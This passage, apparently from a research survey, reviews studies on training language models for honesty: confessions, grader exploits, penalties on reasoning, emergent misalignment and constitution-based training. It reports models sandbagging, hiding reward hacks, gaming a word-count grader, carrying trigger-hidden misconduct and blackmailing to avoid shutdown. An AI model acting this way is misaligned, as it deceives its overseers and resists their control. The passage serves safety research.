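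The test had 90 questions on 12 such topics, with more than 1,500 facts that a full set of answers should contain. Casademunt and colleagues asked a model each question ten times and counted a fact as revealed if the model stated it more often than contradicted it.

They trained on several honesty datasets unrelated to China. After trials on ten other questions, they chose one that resembles the second half of self-report fine-tuning. In this dataset, the model answers a question under a harmless or deceptive system prompt. The user then asks whether that answer was fully honest and unbiased, and the model is trained to reply truthfully. It is not trained on the first answer.

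In the smaller model, which has 8 billion parameters, the share of facts revealed rose from 26% to 73%. The training data didn't contain these facts, so the model must have known them already. The larger, 32-billion-parameter model also improved, but by less. Honesty data written by the Qwen models themselves generally worked better than data written by Claude, so the models probably weren't just copying a Western model's outlook. No technique in the study removed false answers completely.

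It is less clear that the models learned honesty. Training on Alpaca, which was not designed to teach honesty, also made their answers more truthful, though less so than training on the honesty data. The content of the Alpaca responses must matter, because training on them did not help after Casademunt and colleagues had the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 rewrite them. Further fine-tuning alone therefore does not explain the improvement, although it wore away the planted secrets in Basani and colleagues' models. Something in the original responses, perhaps the values of whoever wrote them, counteracted the censorship.

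*Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* (2026) trained models on true or false labels in an unrelated task and then tested them on the same 90 questions. The training changed how the models answered by the same amount whether the labels were true or false. A rise in truthful answers about Tiananmen Square after honesty training is therefore weak evidence of a general disposition, unless training on a matching set of dishonest examples doesn't produce the same rise.

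## Rewarding confessions separately from answers

Self-report fine-tuning requires trainers to know which of the model's earlier statements were false. That is easy for trivia but hard for a long coding task. In 2025, Manas Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI developed a method that doesn't need this knowledge. It uses reinforcement learning to train a second output, called a confession, which the model writes after its answer.

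As OpenAI describes the method, the reasoning model GPT-5 Thinking first answers a request as usual. A system message then prompts it for a confession. The model lists the instructions and goals that its answer should have met, including unstated ones, and assesses whether the answer met each one. It also lists anything it was unsure about. Another model, the grader, scores the confession for completeness and accuracy.

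The confession's score never affects the reward for the answer. If the model passes a coding task's tests by cheating, it keeps that reward and can earn another by admitting what it did. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare this to a tip line where wrongdoers can turn themselves in, collect the reward and keep the proceeds of the crime.

Although the answer and the confession are rewarded separately, the same weights produce both, so training one could still change the other. Dietz avoids this by putting the honest persona in added weights that are switched off while the main model answers.

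### Why admitting a fault might pay best

The grader can make mistakes. If it couldn't, developers could simply use it to penalize cheating. The method instead relies on the idea that a true confession is usually easier to write and check than a convincing lie.

Barak and colleagues give the example of a hard programming task on which a model has a 10% chance of writing a program that works and a 50% chance of fooling the tests with one that doesn't, so cheating earns more reward on average. When the model writes its confession, denying the cheat might also fool the grader 50% of the time. It could instead admit the cheat and show exactly how it tricked the tests. If the grader accepts such an admission more than 50% of the time, admitting earns more reward on average than denying.

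More generally, honesty earns more on average when

v > f

where v is the chance that the grader accepts a true admission and f is the chance that it accepts a denial. Nothing about the separate reward guarantees this. It is most plausible for blatant cheating, because the model knows what it did and the grader has only one specific claim to check. Without the admission, the grader would have to search the whole answer for faults.

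Because the grader doesn't need to know in advance whether an answer broke a rule, developers can request confessions throughout ordinary reinforcement learning. Barak and colleagues see this as a major advantage over special honesty exercises, where a model might learn to confess only when a situation looks like a safety test. Varied training data helped facts and resistance to misleading cues transfer, so it might help confession transfer too.

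### Results on unfamiliar tests

The team trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking at a fairly small scale, then tested it on datasets unlike the training data and designed to provoke misbehavior, such as inventing facts, breaking instructions or scheming. On average, the model misbehaved and failed to confess in 4.4% of runs.

That figure is easy to misread because it is a share of all runs, including those in which the model behaved well. If the model had misbehaved in 10% of runs, it would have failed to confess in 44% of those, compared with about 9% if it had misbehaved in half of all runs.

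*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives more detail. In 11 of the 12 tests, the model confessed to its misbehavior at least half the time. Across five tests of hallucination, in which a model states invented facts, the results were:

| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

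These shares total only 95.3%, so figures calculated from them are approximate. The model confessed to about 93% of its hallucinations, but more than one in five of its confessions were false. A confession here would therefore justify checking an answer but not discarding it.

The figures don't show how much of this came from training, and Boaz Barak has acknowledged that GPT-5 Thinking already confessed quite well without it. In January 2026, Barak and colleagues published a comparison of confessions before and after a newer, somewhat improved version of the training. When the model had behaved well, training made little difference. When it had misbehaved, the trained model was more likely to say that it had violated a specific objective, whereas before this training the model more often said it was unsure whether it had misbehaved.

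Confessions became worse on one test, which concerned sandbagging (deliberately performing badly). In it, the model learns that its developers will not deploy it if it scores above 50%. After training, the model often admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't say it was trying to stay below the threshold. Barak and colleagues regard most of these cases as borderline.

The omission matters, though, because an auditor with the answer key can already see that the answers are wrong, and a confession could add the motive. Barak has said that confessions are currently better at revealing what a model did than why, and that finding out why usually requires an experiment, such as running the same test without the threat about deployment. Barak's point would explain a low score on the test, but not why the score fell after training.

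### A model that gamed its grader

The strongest result in favor of confessions comes from an experiment in which the team deliberately used a weak grader for both the answers and the confessions. The tasks set a word count for each sentence. In one, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The grader was bad at counting, and the model learned to exploit this by writing "(12)" after a sentence that didn't have 12 words.

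According to Gabriel Wu, the grader initially caught about half of the answers with wrong word counts, and fewer as training went on. Yet the model's confessions became more accurate. By the end, the model admitted to nearly all of its wrong word counts, even though the same weak grader scored the confessions.

The argument about easy truths predicts this. A grader that can't reliably check every sentence in a letter may still confirm that one sentence is too long once the model points it out. The experiment also shows that a reward can go wrong for one output and still work for another. However, the team didn't repeat the run without confession training, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the confession reward.

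### Honesty or thoroughness

Samuel Marks doubts that the training made the model more honest. He had argued that honesty training generalizes only if it includes situations in which the model would otherwise have lied, and it's unclear whether OpenAI's training included any. The ordinary tasks gave the model no particular reason to lie in a confession. The tests provoked misbehavior but may not have pressured the model to lie about it afterward.

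OpenAI's analysis of errors supports Marks's view. The team examined the trained model's mistaken confessions and found none in which it seemed to have left out a fault on purpose. The mistakes came from confusion or ambiguous instructions. Wu then reported that the untrained model's mistakes included no deliberate omissions either. If neither model was hiding anything, training can't have made the model more willing to admit faults it would otherwise have hidden. Marks's best guess is that the trained model was more thorough or better at writing confessions.

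Marks had also suggested that the model might just have learned what the grader scored highly. Wu replied that the training and the tests used different graders. The training grader had general instructions to score how accurate the confession was. In each test, a separate grader answered a specific question, such as whether the confession suggested that the model had answered problems incorrectly. Marks accepted that this made simple overfitting unlikely.

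Wu pointed out a related possibility. The training grader tended to score longer confessions higher, and a longer confession contains more sentences that a test grader might count as an admission. If this affected the results, false confessions should also have become more common, and they did increase slightly on some tests.

Barak and Wu think the word-count experiment is better evidence of honesty. In that experiment, the model learned to deceive its grader without anyone training it to, and many ordinary training tasks have similar loopholes. Wu also argues that trying harder to find the truth is, for most purposes, close to being more honest.

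Calling this honesty stretches the word. A mechanic who starts rechecking every wheel nut before handing back a car has become more careful, which is good for customers. But that is little evidence about whether the mechanic would admit to a loose nut when doing so was against the mechanic's interest. The difference may not matter to someone who just wants to know about faults in a model's work, but it matters a great deal for predicting what a model will do when it has something to hide.

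Marks and the OpenAI researchers also disagree about what would have happened in the word-count experiment without confession training. Barak expected the rate of admission to stay flat. Marks weakly expected it to rise anyway, based on unpublished experiments in which models that learned to cheat were then asked to identify cheating. If Marks is right, the model's nearly perfect record of admission is poor evidence that the confession reward worked. Even if Barak is right and the reward produced that record, it might have done so by teaching the model to check its work more carefully.

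### An experiment that could decide it

A decisive test needs a situation in which the untrained model lies in its confession. Li and colleagues' tasks with hidden objectives are one candidate, since GPT-4.1 almost always denied having such an objective. Researchers could find a model that lies on these tasks and train three copies of it:

- one on ordinary tasks without confessions
- one on the same tasks with rewards for accurate confessions
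- one on the same tasks with rewards for detailed reports, but only about answers that contained no faults.

If thoroughness explains OpenAI's results, the copy that wrote detailed reports on faultless answers and the copy trained on confessions should become about equally willing to reveal their objectives. If confession training teaches honesty, the copy trained on confessions should reveal much more. The test would have to use tasks that none of the three copies saw in training.

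Marks also suggests having the user ask for the confession in an ordinary follow-up question, to test whether the special format makes a difference. Barak is cautiously optimistic that it does, but the honest-only block that Anthropic tried to create lied about the same things as the assistant, which is a reason to doubt it.

A small independent reproduction with Qwen3-8B tested confessions under pressure, again using word counts. Training made confessions more honest, including when the prompt mentioned a reviewer who liked confident answers or warned that failures would count against the model's score. But when the prompt told the model to always claim full compliance, the model admitted only about 3% of its failures, both before and after training.

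The same project gave models without confession training a stronger instruction to count every word before confessing, which eliminated most of the false reports. Those models had mostly failed to check their work, which fits Marks's explanation better than the idea that they were lying. The results under pressure are therefore hard to interpret too, since a model that falsely reports compliance may not have checked.

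### Faults the grader cannot see

Confessions are most needed where faults are hard to detect, but the argument for them is also weakest there. Suppose a model has subtly tampered with how its success is measured. Critics of the method give, as an illustration, a 0.1% chance that the grader detects the tampering by itself and a 5% chance that it fails to understand a truthful explanation and marks the confession as inaccurate. With those odds, the grader would mark down a truthful confession more often than a false denial.

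Suppose an accepted confession earns 1 point and a rejected one earns 0. A model that hides its tampering then earns 0.999 on average, compared with 0.95 for admitting it, so the condition v > f no longer holds. The model's best strategy is to confess to a few trivial faults, so that the report looks candid, and leave out the tampering.

Barak replied that OpenAI was exploring graders that use more computation than the model they grade, along with heavy penalties for leaving things out. A better grader would help, but a penalty works poorly if the grader almost never catches the omission. In this example, the penalty would have to be more than 49 points for honesty to score higher on average.

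Another proposal is to give a bonus for admitting something serious. Here a bonus of just over 0.05 points would be enough. But if the grader understood only 20% of true explanations, the bonus would have to be about 4 points, which would also encourage a model to invent serious faults that the grader would believe.

Paul Christiano and colleagues had described a more general version of this problem about four years earlier, under the name "eliciting latent knowledge". In their example, an AI system guards a diamond and reports whether it is safe. A thief steals the diamond and tapes a photograph of it over the camera lens. A system that reports what it knows will say that the diamond is gone, but one that reports what a human would conclude from the camera will say that it is safe. A human who trusts the picture will reward the second answer.

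In most training examples, the two systems give the same report and earn the same reward. When rewards are equal, the outcome depends on the model's starting tendencies, as in the toy model of weighted policies. The situation here is worse because the system that predicts the human's conclusion earns more whenever the human is fooled.

Defenders of confessions reply that a pretrained model may start with a strong tendency to report what it knows, which occasional grading errors would not overturn. They add that a model takes a risk by lying when it is unsure what the grader can detect. Critics respond that the grading errors aren't random, since they consistently favor confessions that match what the grader would have concluded anyway. The risk of getting caught also shrinks as models get better at predicting their graders.

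Developers could plant subtle opportunities to cheat in training tasks and reward the model for reporting them. The grader could then recognize even a well-hidden fault, because developers would already know about it. But the model would also have to report faults that nobody had planted, and it might instead learn to recognize the planted ones. The method would therefore depend on honest reporting carrying over from planted faults to others, which is the kind of transfer that confessions were supposed to provide.

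### Google's penalty on written reasoning

A model's written reasoning can also reveal misconduct. Barak and colleagues compared how well a monitoring model did when given the confession, the reasoning or both. The monitor often did worse with confessions than with reasoning, perhaps because many of the tests asked whether a hint or bias had influenced the answer, and such influence doesn't break a rule. Adding confessions to the reasoning helped in some cases. Reasoning can also reveal problems that nobody thought to ask about, while confessions still work when a model answers without writing out its reasoning.

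A model's written reasoning is useful to a monitor partly because developers usually try not to reward or punish its contents. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a passage from the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) in which Google estimates the effect of doing so. Google analyzed an existing small training run, not part of any production model, in which training also acted on the written reasoning. In effect, this penalized the model for discussing its shortcuts, or reward hacks.

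During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, unmentioned ones became about four times as common.

Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement while the behavior got worse. In a comparable run where the scoring no longer had access to the reasoning, the model mentioned its hacks at about the same rate throughout. The penalty therefore probably caused the model to stop mentioning them, although this evidence comes from comparing existing runs rather than from an experiment designed to test the effect.

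Google's penalty and OpenAI's confession reward both act on what a model writes about its own misconduct. A model could avoid the penalty by keeping quiet, but it earns the reward by giving an accurate account. Consistency training on saved answers had a milder version of the penalty's effect, making models less likely to mention the cues that had swayed them. Both the penalty and consistency training favored text that a well-behaved model might have written, whether or not the model had behaved well.

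Developers who want honesty have to reward models for accurately reporting what they did. Rewarding reasoning that doesn't mention cheating is easier, but it can produce a model that cheats without saying so. Confession training carries a similar risk when the grader can't tell a true report from a false but plausible one, because it then rewards reports for seeming honest.

It is also hard to keep written reasoning from affecting rewards. OpenAI had a policy against grading this reasoning, but later found through an automated search that the company had accidentally done so in training runs for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking.

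## How dishonesty spreads from narrow training

Developers can also damage a model's honesty by accident, with training examples that seem to have nothing to do with it. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code that contained security flaws. The resulting model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for eradicating humanity.

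The flawed code alone doesn't explain the effect. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the misconduct did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the prompt framed as educational. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also reports that GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on wrong advice in any of several fields, but not after training on correct advice in the same fields.

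In the same study, just 200 benign examples fully suppressed the misconduct that insecure code had caused. But according to Domingues and colleagues, later work found that some remedies only hide the misconduct. The model passes the standard tests but misbehaves again when a prompt contains the right trigger.

### Lying under pressure

Most early tests of emergent misalignment looked for harmful or disturbing answers, which a model can give without lying. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested honesty directly in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*. In their main test, MASK, a model first answers a neutral question, which is used to establish what it believes. The model is then given a reason to say something else, such as the role of a salesperson for a product that contains harmful substances. The honesty score measures how often the model sticks to what it believes.

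The paper's best-known finding is that honesty can fall by more than 20% when only 1% of the training examples are bad. For the 1% case, the researchers mixed about 100 wrong medical answers into 10,000 ordinary examples from Alpaca. The finding comes from Qwen2.5-7B, whose score fell by 25% of its original value on one part of MASK, in which the prompt supplies the relevant facts. For Llama 3.1 8B, the paper's text gives a drop of 8%, but its detailed scores show a small rise, from 47.8 to 50.4.

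A fairer comparison is with a model trained on the ordinary examples alone. That training raised Llama's score to 62.8, so adding the bad answers lowered it by about 12 points, or 20%. By this standard, the finding roughly holds for both models, but not on every part of MASK. On questions about statistics, training on the ordinary examples alone cut Llama's score from 70.8 to 29.2, and adding 1% bad answers made no further difference.

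After training on insecure code, wrong mathematics or wrong medical advice, the models also became less likely to admit that they didn't know the answer to an unanswerable question.

Bad examples can come from users too. Hu and colleagues simulated conversations with an AI therapist in which some users wanted support for harmful choices, such as going back to binge drinking. They then trained Llama on the conversations that users rated highest and tested it on DeceptionBench, which measures how often a model's answers contradict its own written reasoning. The deception rate was 27.9% when no users wanted such support, 30.5% when a tenth did and 36.5% when all did. DeceptionBench has only 180 questions, so the first increase could easily be due to chance.

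### A change of character

Training a model on bad code or bad medical advice can make it lie about other things. One popular explanation is that the training changes the model's general picture of who the assistant is. In pretraining, a model learns to continue text by many kinds of writer, including careful experts, flatterers and swindlers. Later training makes a helpful assistant the usual speaker. On this account, a bad answer in the training data is evidence that the speaker is someone else, who would behave differently on other subjects too.

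A few examples could have a wide effect if they change which kind of speaker the model takes itself to be imitating. Suppose the model starts with odds of 99 to 1 that the speaker is careful rather than malicious, and that a malicious speaker is ten times as likely to write a certain piece of insecure code. By Bayes' rule, one such example lowers the odds to 9.9 to 1, and a second lowers them to about 1 to 1. If the user wanted insecure code for a class on security, a careful speaker would be just as likely to write it, and the odds would not change. Fine-tuning doesn't literally apply Bayes' rule, but a similar effect would explain why the educational examples were harmless.

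Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, tested the idea by training on characters directly. They had GPT-5 answer questions about health, careers and cars as three characters: an evil assistant, a sycophantic one and a "hallucinating" one that confidently makes things up. GPT-5 wrote 6,000 answers for each character in each field. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-14B on one character in one field, then had a judging model score how strongly the character showed in their answers in the other fields.

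Sycophancy and fabrication showed strongly in the new fields. Malice appeared more weakly, perhaps because earlier safety training had made the models more resistant to it. These results show only that the same behavior transfers to new subjects. For example, a model that had learned to flatter people about their health also flattered them about their cars. That is less surprising than a model lying after it learns to write insecure code.

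Su and colleagues also found that models trained on the evil character kept their general knowledge, so their malice did not come from lost ability. Models trained on ordinary wrong advice lost some knowledge but showed almost no malice. The second result seems to conflict with the effect of wrong advice on GPT-4o, but these models were small, and the measure of malice counted only clear intent to harm or control people and the promotion of illegal or unethical acts.

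When the training data showed a bad character only after a trigger phrase, the models displayed it when the phrase was present and behaved almost normally otherwise. A bad character can therefore spread across subjects and still stay hidden until an arbitrary cue appears, much as Alice's refusals depended on a label.

Su and colleagues found some support for this explanation in that malicious behavior rose with activity along an internal direction that represents the evil character, though they describe this evidence as correlational.

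Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the model does not take on a general evil character. They took 822 prompts that people had written to chatbots and used the original model's activations to measure how far each one was from the bad training examples. After training, the model gave less harmful answers to the prompts that were farther away. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training data, but the team calculated it on averages for groups of up to 20 prompts, which makes a pattern look more consistent than it is for single prompts.

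They then compared training on insecure code with instructing a model to be evil. In four models trained on insecure code, the correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and the harmfulness of the response averaged −0.75, so the models misbehaved most on prompts that resembled their training. When they instead gave the original models an evil system prompt, they found no consistent pattern. The correlation averaged −0.08 but ranged from −0.66 in one model to +0.69 in another.

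The format of the training data also mattered. When Li, Dai and colleagues rewrote bad advice as code and insecure code as advice without changing the content, misconduct fell by about half on average. They also tried to repair a model trained on bad medical advice by removing an internal direction associated with misconduct. Removing the direction found in that model cut its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the one found in a model trained on insecure code raised the rate to 15.3%. Two models that both look broadly misaligned may therefore have changed in different ways.

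These results are evidence against a complete change of character that affects every situation equally. They are compatible with a partial change, in which a character learned from medical advice appears more often when a request resembles one for medical advice. The study scored harmfulness in general rather than lying specifically, so lying might follow a different pattern.

### Whether vice spreads more easily than virtue

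Bad behavior is reported to spread more dramatically than good behavior, but this could be because the models already behave well before the narrow training. A model that is honest 95% of the time can become at most 5 percentage points more honest, but up to 95 points less honest. A fair comparison would use models with room to change in both directions, and training that differs only in whether it teaches good or bad behavior.

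Hu and colleagues did something similar with advice on finance and law. The table shows honesty scores from the part of MASK that supplies the facts. In the table, "wrong" means severely wrong.

| Model | Before | Correct finance | Wrong finance | Correct law | Wrong law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.8 | 49.3 | 15.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8 | 64.2 | 18.3 | 65.7 | 16.8 |
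| Qwen3-32B | 32.1 | 39.1 | 12.8 | 39.1 | 9.5 |

Training on correct advice raised honesty by 1 to 7 points, while training on wrong advice lowered it by 19 to 42. High starting scores can't explain the difference, because every model could have gained more than 40 points.

Domingues and colleagues made a larger comparison. They fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen sets of bad answers, and for twelve of these sets they also trained on good answers to the same prompts. They then tested for eight kinds of misconduct on subjects outside the training. The deception test used questions from MASK, on which the original models deceived between 46% and 70% of the time. The study reports each change as a share of the room for getting worse:

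change = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

The average change in deception was +0.429 after training on bad answers and −0.114 after training on good ones. For a model that starts with a deception rate of 58%, the middle of the range, bad answers would raise the rate by 18 points, to 76%, and good answers would lower it by about 5, to 53%. The rise is 43% of the largest possible increase (42 points), while the fall is only 8% of the largest possible decrease (58 points). Sycophancy rose by 0.127 after training on bad answers and did not change after training on good ones.

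Deception also spread more readily than most other misconduct, and it increased the most for nine of the thirteen bad training sets. Models trained on wrong mathematics gave no misaligned answers to the eight questions that many studies use to detect emergent misalignment, but their deception rose by 0.31 on the same scale.

These figures are imprecise because each combination of model and data had only one training run, and the two judging models agreed only modestly with a human about which answers were deceptive (0.44 and 0.36, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The effect also varied greatly between models. Qwen3.8-27B barely changed on any measure, possibly because its unusual architecture limited what the fine-tuning could change.

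Other results from Hu and colleagues don't fit the pattern. On DeceptionBench, across two small models and three subjects, training on correct answers lowered the deception rate by an average of 2.3 points and training on severely wrong answers raised it by 3.1, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the part of MASK that asks for disinformation, training on severely wrong medical advice raised the honesty score of Qwen3-32B from 28 to 100. The model may just have become worse at writing what the prompt requested, since wrong medical advice is unlikely to have made it more honest.

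On balance, bad behavior spread further than good behavior in the matched experiments. But the experiments matched the prompts, not how much the answers required the model to change. A modern assistant already gives mostly correct advice, so training it on more changes little, while severely wrong advice is very unlike what it would have written. In the calculation about speakers, a correct answer would hardly change the odds. Samuel Marks's condition for honesty training leads to the same prediction, because correct advice gives a model no practice at telling the truth where it would otherwise have lied.

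Good behavior spread much further when the training required the model to change, as in self-report fine-tuning and in the honesty training that Casademunt and colleagues gave a censored model. Ordinary chat data also helped the censored model, however. Both models had much room to improve.

None of these studies used a more balanced test, which would use questions that a model answers honestly about half the time. One copy of the model would train on the honest answers and another on the dishonest ones, so both would have to change by about the same amount.

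### Whether honesty is one thing inside the model

Broad changes in honesty would be easy to explain if models had a single internal state for honesty that training could strengthen or weaken. Two studies from 2026 seem to reach opposite conclusions about whether they have one.

Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, trained two copies of each of five small models, one on correct answers to TruthfulQA questions and the other on plausible wrong answers. Zolfaghari then used TruthfulQA to train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to tell the two copies apart. For four of the models, the probe also worked almost perfectly on MMLU questions about subjects such as chemistry and world history, with an AUC above 0.99. For the smallest model, the AUC was 0.91.

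Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, collected lies that open models told in 12 settings. In one, the model acts as a family's publicist and denies a relative's criminal conviction. In another, it plays chess badly because the prompt includes a threat to shut it down if it plays too well. The researchers then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to say whether they had lied, training on half the types of lie and testing on the other half.

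AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie used in training. On other types it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than prompting a model without this training. Adding more types of lie to the training did not help. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, scored 0.98 to 0.99 with prompting alone.

The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of transfer. Zolfaghari changed the questions, but the falsehoods were always wrong answers to factual questions, while Hopkins and colleagues changed the kind of lie. So a detector could recognize wrong answers on every subject and still miss a model that pretends to be bad at chess.

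Zolfaghari's probes may not have detected dishonesty at all. Zolfaghari compared two separately trained copies, never a lie and a true statement from the same model, and doesn't assume that the "dishonest" copy knew the right answers. Fine-tuning also leaves traces unrelated to honesty. When Zolfaghari trained two copies on random data, a probe could tell those apart too, with an AUC of 0.99 or more. These traces mostly lay in a different direction from the difference between the honest and dishonest copies, so they probably don't fully explain the result, but Zolfaghari warns that they may have contributed.

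The probes also failed on reworded TruthfulQA questions, where AUC fell to 0.52–0.59. Zolfaghari concludes that the probes depended on the wording of the questions. This is puzzling, because the probes worked on MMLU questions, which are also worded differently.

Hopkins and colleagues offer three possible reasons why their detectors failed on new lies. A model may have no access to the cause of its own answer, in which case training could not teach it to report that cause. Some of the "lies" may be reflexes, such as agreeing with whatever the user says. And a model may hold different beliefs while it plays a role. In all three cases, a detector could do well on familiar lies by learning their surface features. The transfer results fit this explanation. A detector trained on false denials of one ability also caught deliberately bad chess, but detectors trained on factual lies did not work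 on roleplay.

Some of the errors may be in the labels. When GPT-5 checked which answers were really lies, about a quarter of the labels changed.

Narrow training can also change some honest behaviors more than others. *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned models to show narcissistic, psychopathic or Machiavellian traits. On average, their rate of deceptive lies rose from about 34% to 48%, while a separate measure of honesty toward others fell only from 80% to 77%. If a single internal setting controlled honesty, both measures should have changed substantially.

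Dishonesty can spread without such a setting. If training on bad advice makes a model more likely to talk like a swindler, flattery, invented facts and lies to customers could all increase together, even if the model produces each of them differently. This would also explain how lying can spread widely even though a detector trained on one kind of lie misses another.

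## Teaching principles and character instead of responses

If training on bad advice can change what kind of character a model plays, developers might be able to use the same effect on purpose. They would teach the model what kind of assistant it is and why it should act as it does, then leave it to work out particular cases. Anthropic does some of this with its constitution, a long document about how its Claude models should behave and why. The alternative is to train behaviors one at a time, such as admitting uncertainty about drug doses.

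A model trained on descriptions of an honest character might learn only to talk about honesty. Training on narrow exercises, meanwhile, can have broader effects. Self-report training taught GPT-4.1 to admit to false answers, and the model then also admitted to hidden objectives.

### The case for each approach

The main argument for teaching dispositions is that nobody can list every situation a model will face. Anthropic ran into this problem with Claude 4, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the blackmail mostly to a gap in the safety training, which was almost all ordinary chat. In the scenarios, the model worked as an agent that could read email and use tools, and what it had learned in chat did not carry over well enough.

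Another argument is that a narrow rule can teach a model something unintended about itself. Anthropic's constitution gives the example of training Claude to always recommend professional help when someone raises an emotional topic, even when this doesn't serve the person. Claude might learn that it is the kind of entity that cares more about covering itself than about the person's needs, and act accordingly elsewhere. This is plausible because models trained on bad medical advice became dishonest more broadly, although that advice was much worse than an overcautious rule.

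Behaviors, however, are easier to specify, check and correct. If developers train a model to report every failed test of its code, an auditor can count the failures it leaves out. It is harder to check whether a model is honest in general, because people disagree about which omissions are dishonest. Outsiders also can't easily predict what a model will do from a document that tells it to use good judgment. A mistake in describing a model's character could do harm on any topic, whereas the harm from a badly written rule about drug doses should be limited to questions about drug doses.

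That last point holds only if training a narrow behavior leaves other behaviors unchanged, and Anthropic's example calls that into question. The two sides therefore disagree partly about a fact that experiments can settle. If narrow training rarely affects other behaviors, developers have to train many behaviors but can predict the effect of training each one. If it often does, training a few well-chosen behaviors might be enough, but training a badly chosen one is dangerous.

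Failures that developers can measure are also easier to fix automatically. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents work on ten such failures, including deception and sycophancy. Each agent proposed a method, trained a model for about half an hour and tried to improve its benchmark scores. The best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents had not used, to audits with longer conversations and to larger models, so training aimed at a measured behavior can evidently still have wider effects.

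### Adding reasons to good conduct

Kutasov and colleagues first tried to reduce the blackmail by training on situations like the test. They had Claude generate scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as sabotaging a rival system. They kept about 10,000 responses in which the AI didn't misbehave, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them. Misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%.

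They then added instructions to the system prompt used to generate the responses, for example to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to be open about uncertainty, and removed these instructions before training. The AI still behaved well in every example, but it was more likely to discuss the ethics of its choice instead of just ignoring the temptation. Training on these examples reduced misconduct to about 3%.

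The last dataset differed in that the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. In one conversation, a security architect for a power grid asks whether to let automated defenses act on a larger share of the network without human approval. Claude replies that it shouldn't choose the share, because it doesn't know the grid well enough and the decision belongs to the people responsible. It then helps the architect think through the options. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after each kind of training, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. A token is a fragment of text, often a word or part of one.

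| Training data | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Situations like the test, with good conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of situation, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the data with ethical reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice data worked as well as training on about 28 times as much data resembling the test. It also gave the best overall result on a separate automated audit covering a wider range of misbehavior. This is good evidence of transfer, because the model learned to give advice in chat but was tested while acting alone with tools.

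Training on situations like the test can also hide a problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, had trained on such situations and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations very different from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. The blackmail score alone would not have revealed this, just as the A-labeled questions alone would not have revealed Alice's refusals.

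Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons for an action matter more than the action itself. Their results fit this, but their experiments did not isolate the effect of the reasons. The advice went through several rounds of drafting. In the last round, Claude rewrote each response to fit the relevant part of the constitution as closely as possible. Without that round, the misconduct rate was 19%, hardly better than with no training, even though the conversations were about the same dilemmas. The rewriting could have helped by improving the reasons, the judgment or the tone. Deleting the reasons from the finished responses and training on what was left would be a cleaner test.

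### Documents about Claude

The constitution can also be used as training material. Kutasov and colleagues used synthetic document fine-tuning to teach Claude what the constitution contains, training it on machine-written texts such as blog posts, papers and podcast transcripts. They added fictional stories in which an AI behaves admirably and the narrator describes how it reaches its decisions. Training on a large collection of both reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though none of the stories was specifically about blackmail.

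Documents taught the constitution's contents better than conversations did. For each set of documents, the team made a matching set of conversations in which a user asks a question and the assistant answers with the same information. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution more accurately and did better on a hallucination test. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that when the assistant in a conversation confidently states things the model has never read, the model may learn that the assistant makes things up. If they are right, a dataset meant to teach good values could make a model less honest.

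A model might still memorize the constitution without acting on it. Across models trained on different amounts and mixtures of documents, those that recalled the constitution better also blackmailed less. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because more training could have improved recall and behavior independently.

The effect also persisted through reinforcement learning. The team took a smaller model, made four versions of it, some trained on the documents and some not, and then trained them all in environments that reward harmless behavior. The versions trained on the documents kept their advantage. This was a fairly gentle test, since the rewards encouraged the same kind of conduct as the documents. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit flawed scoring if its training rewarded that.

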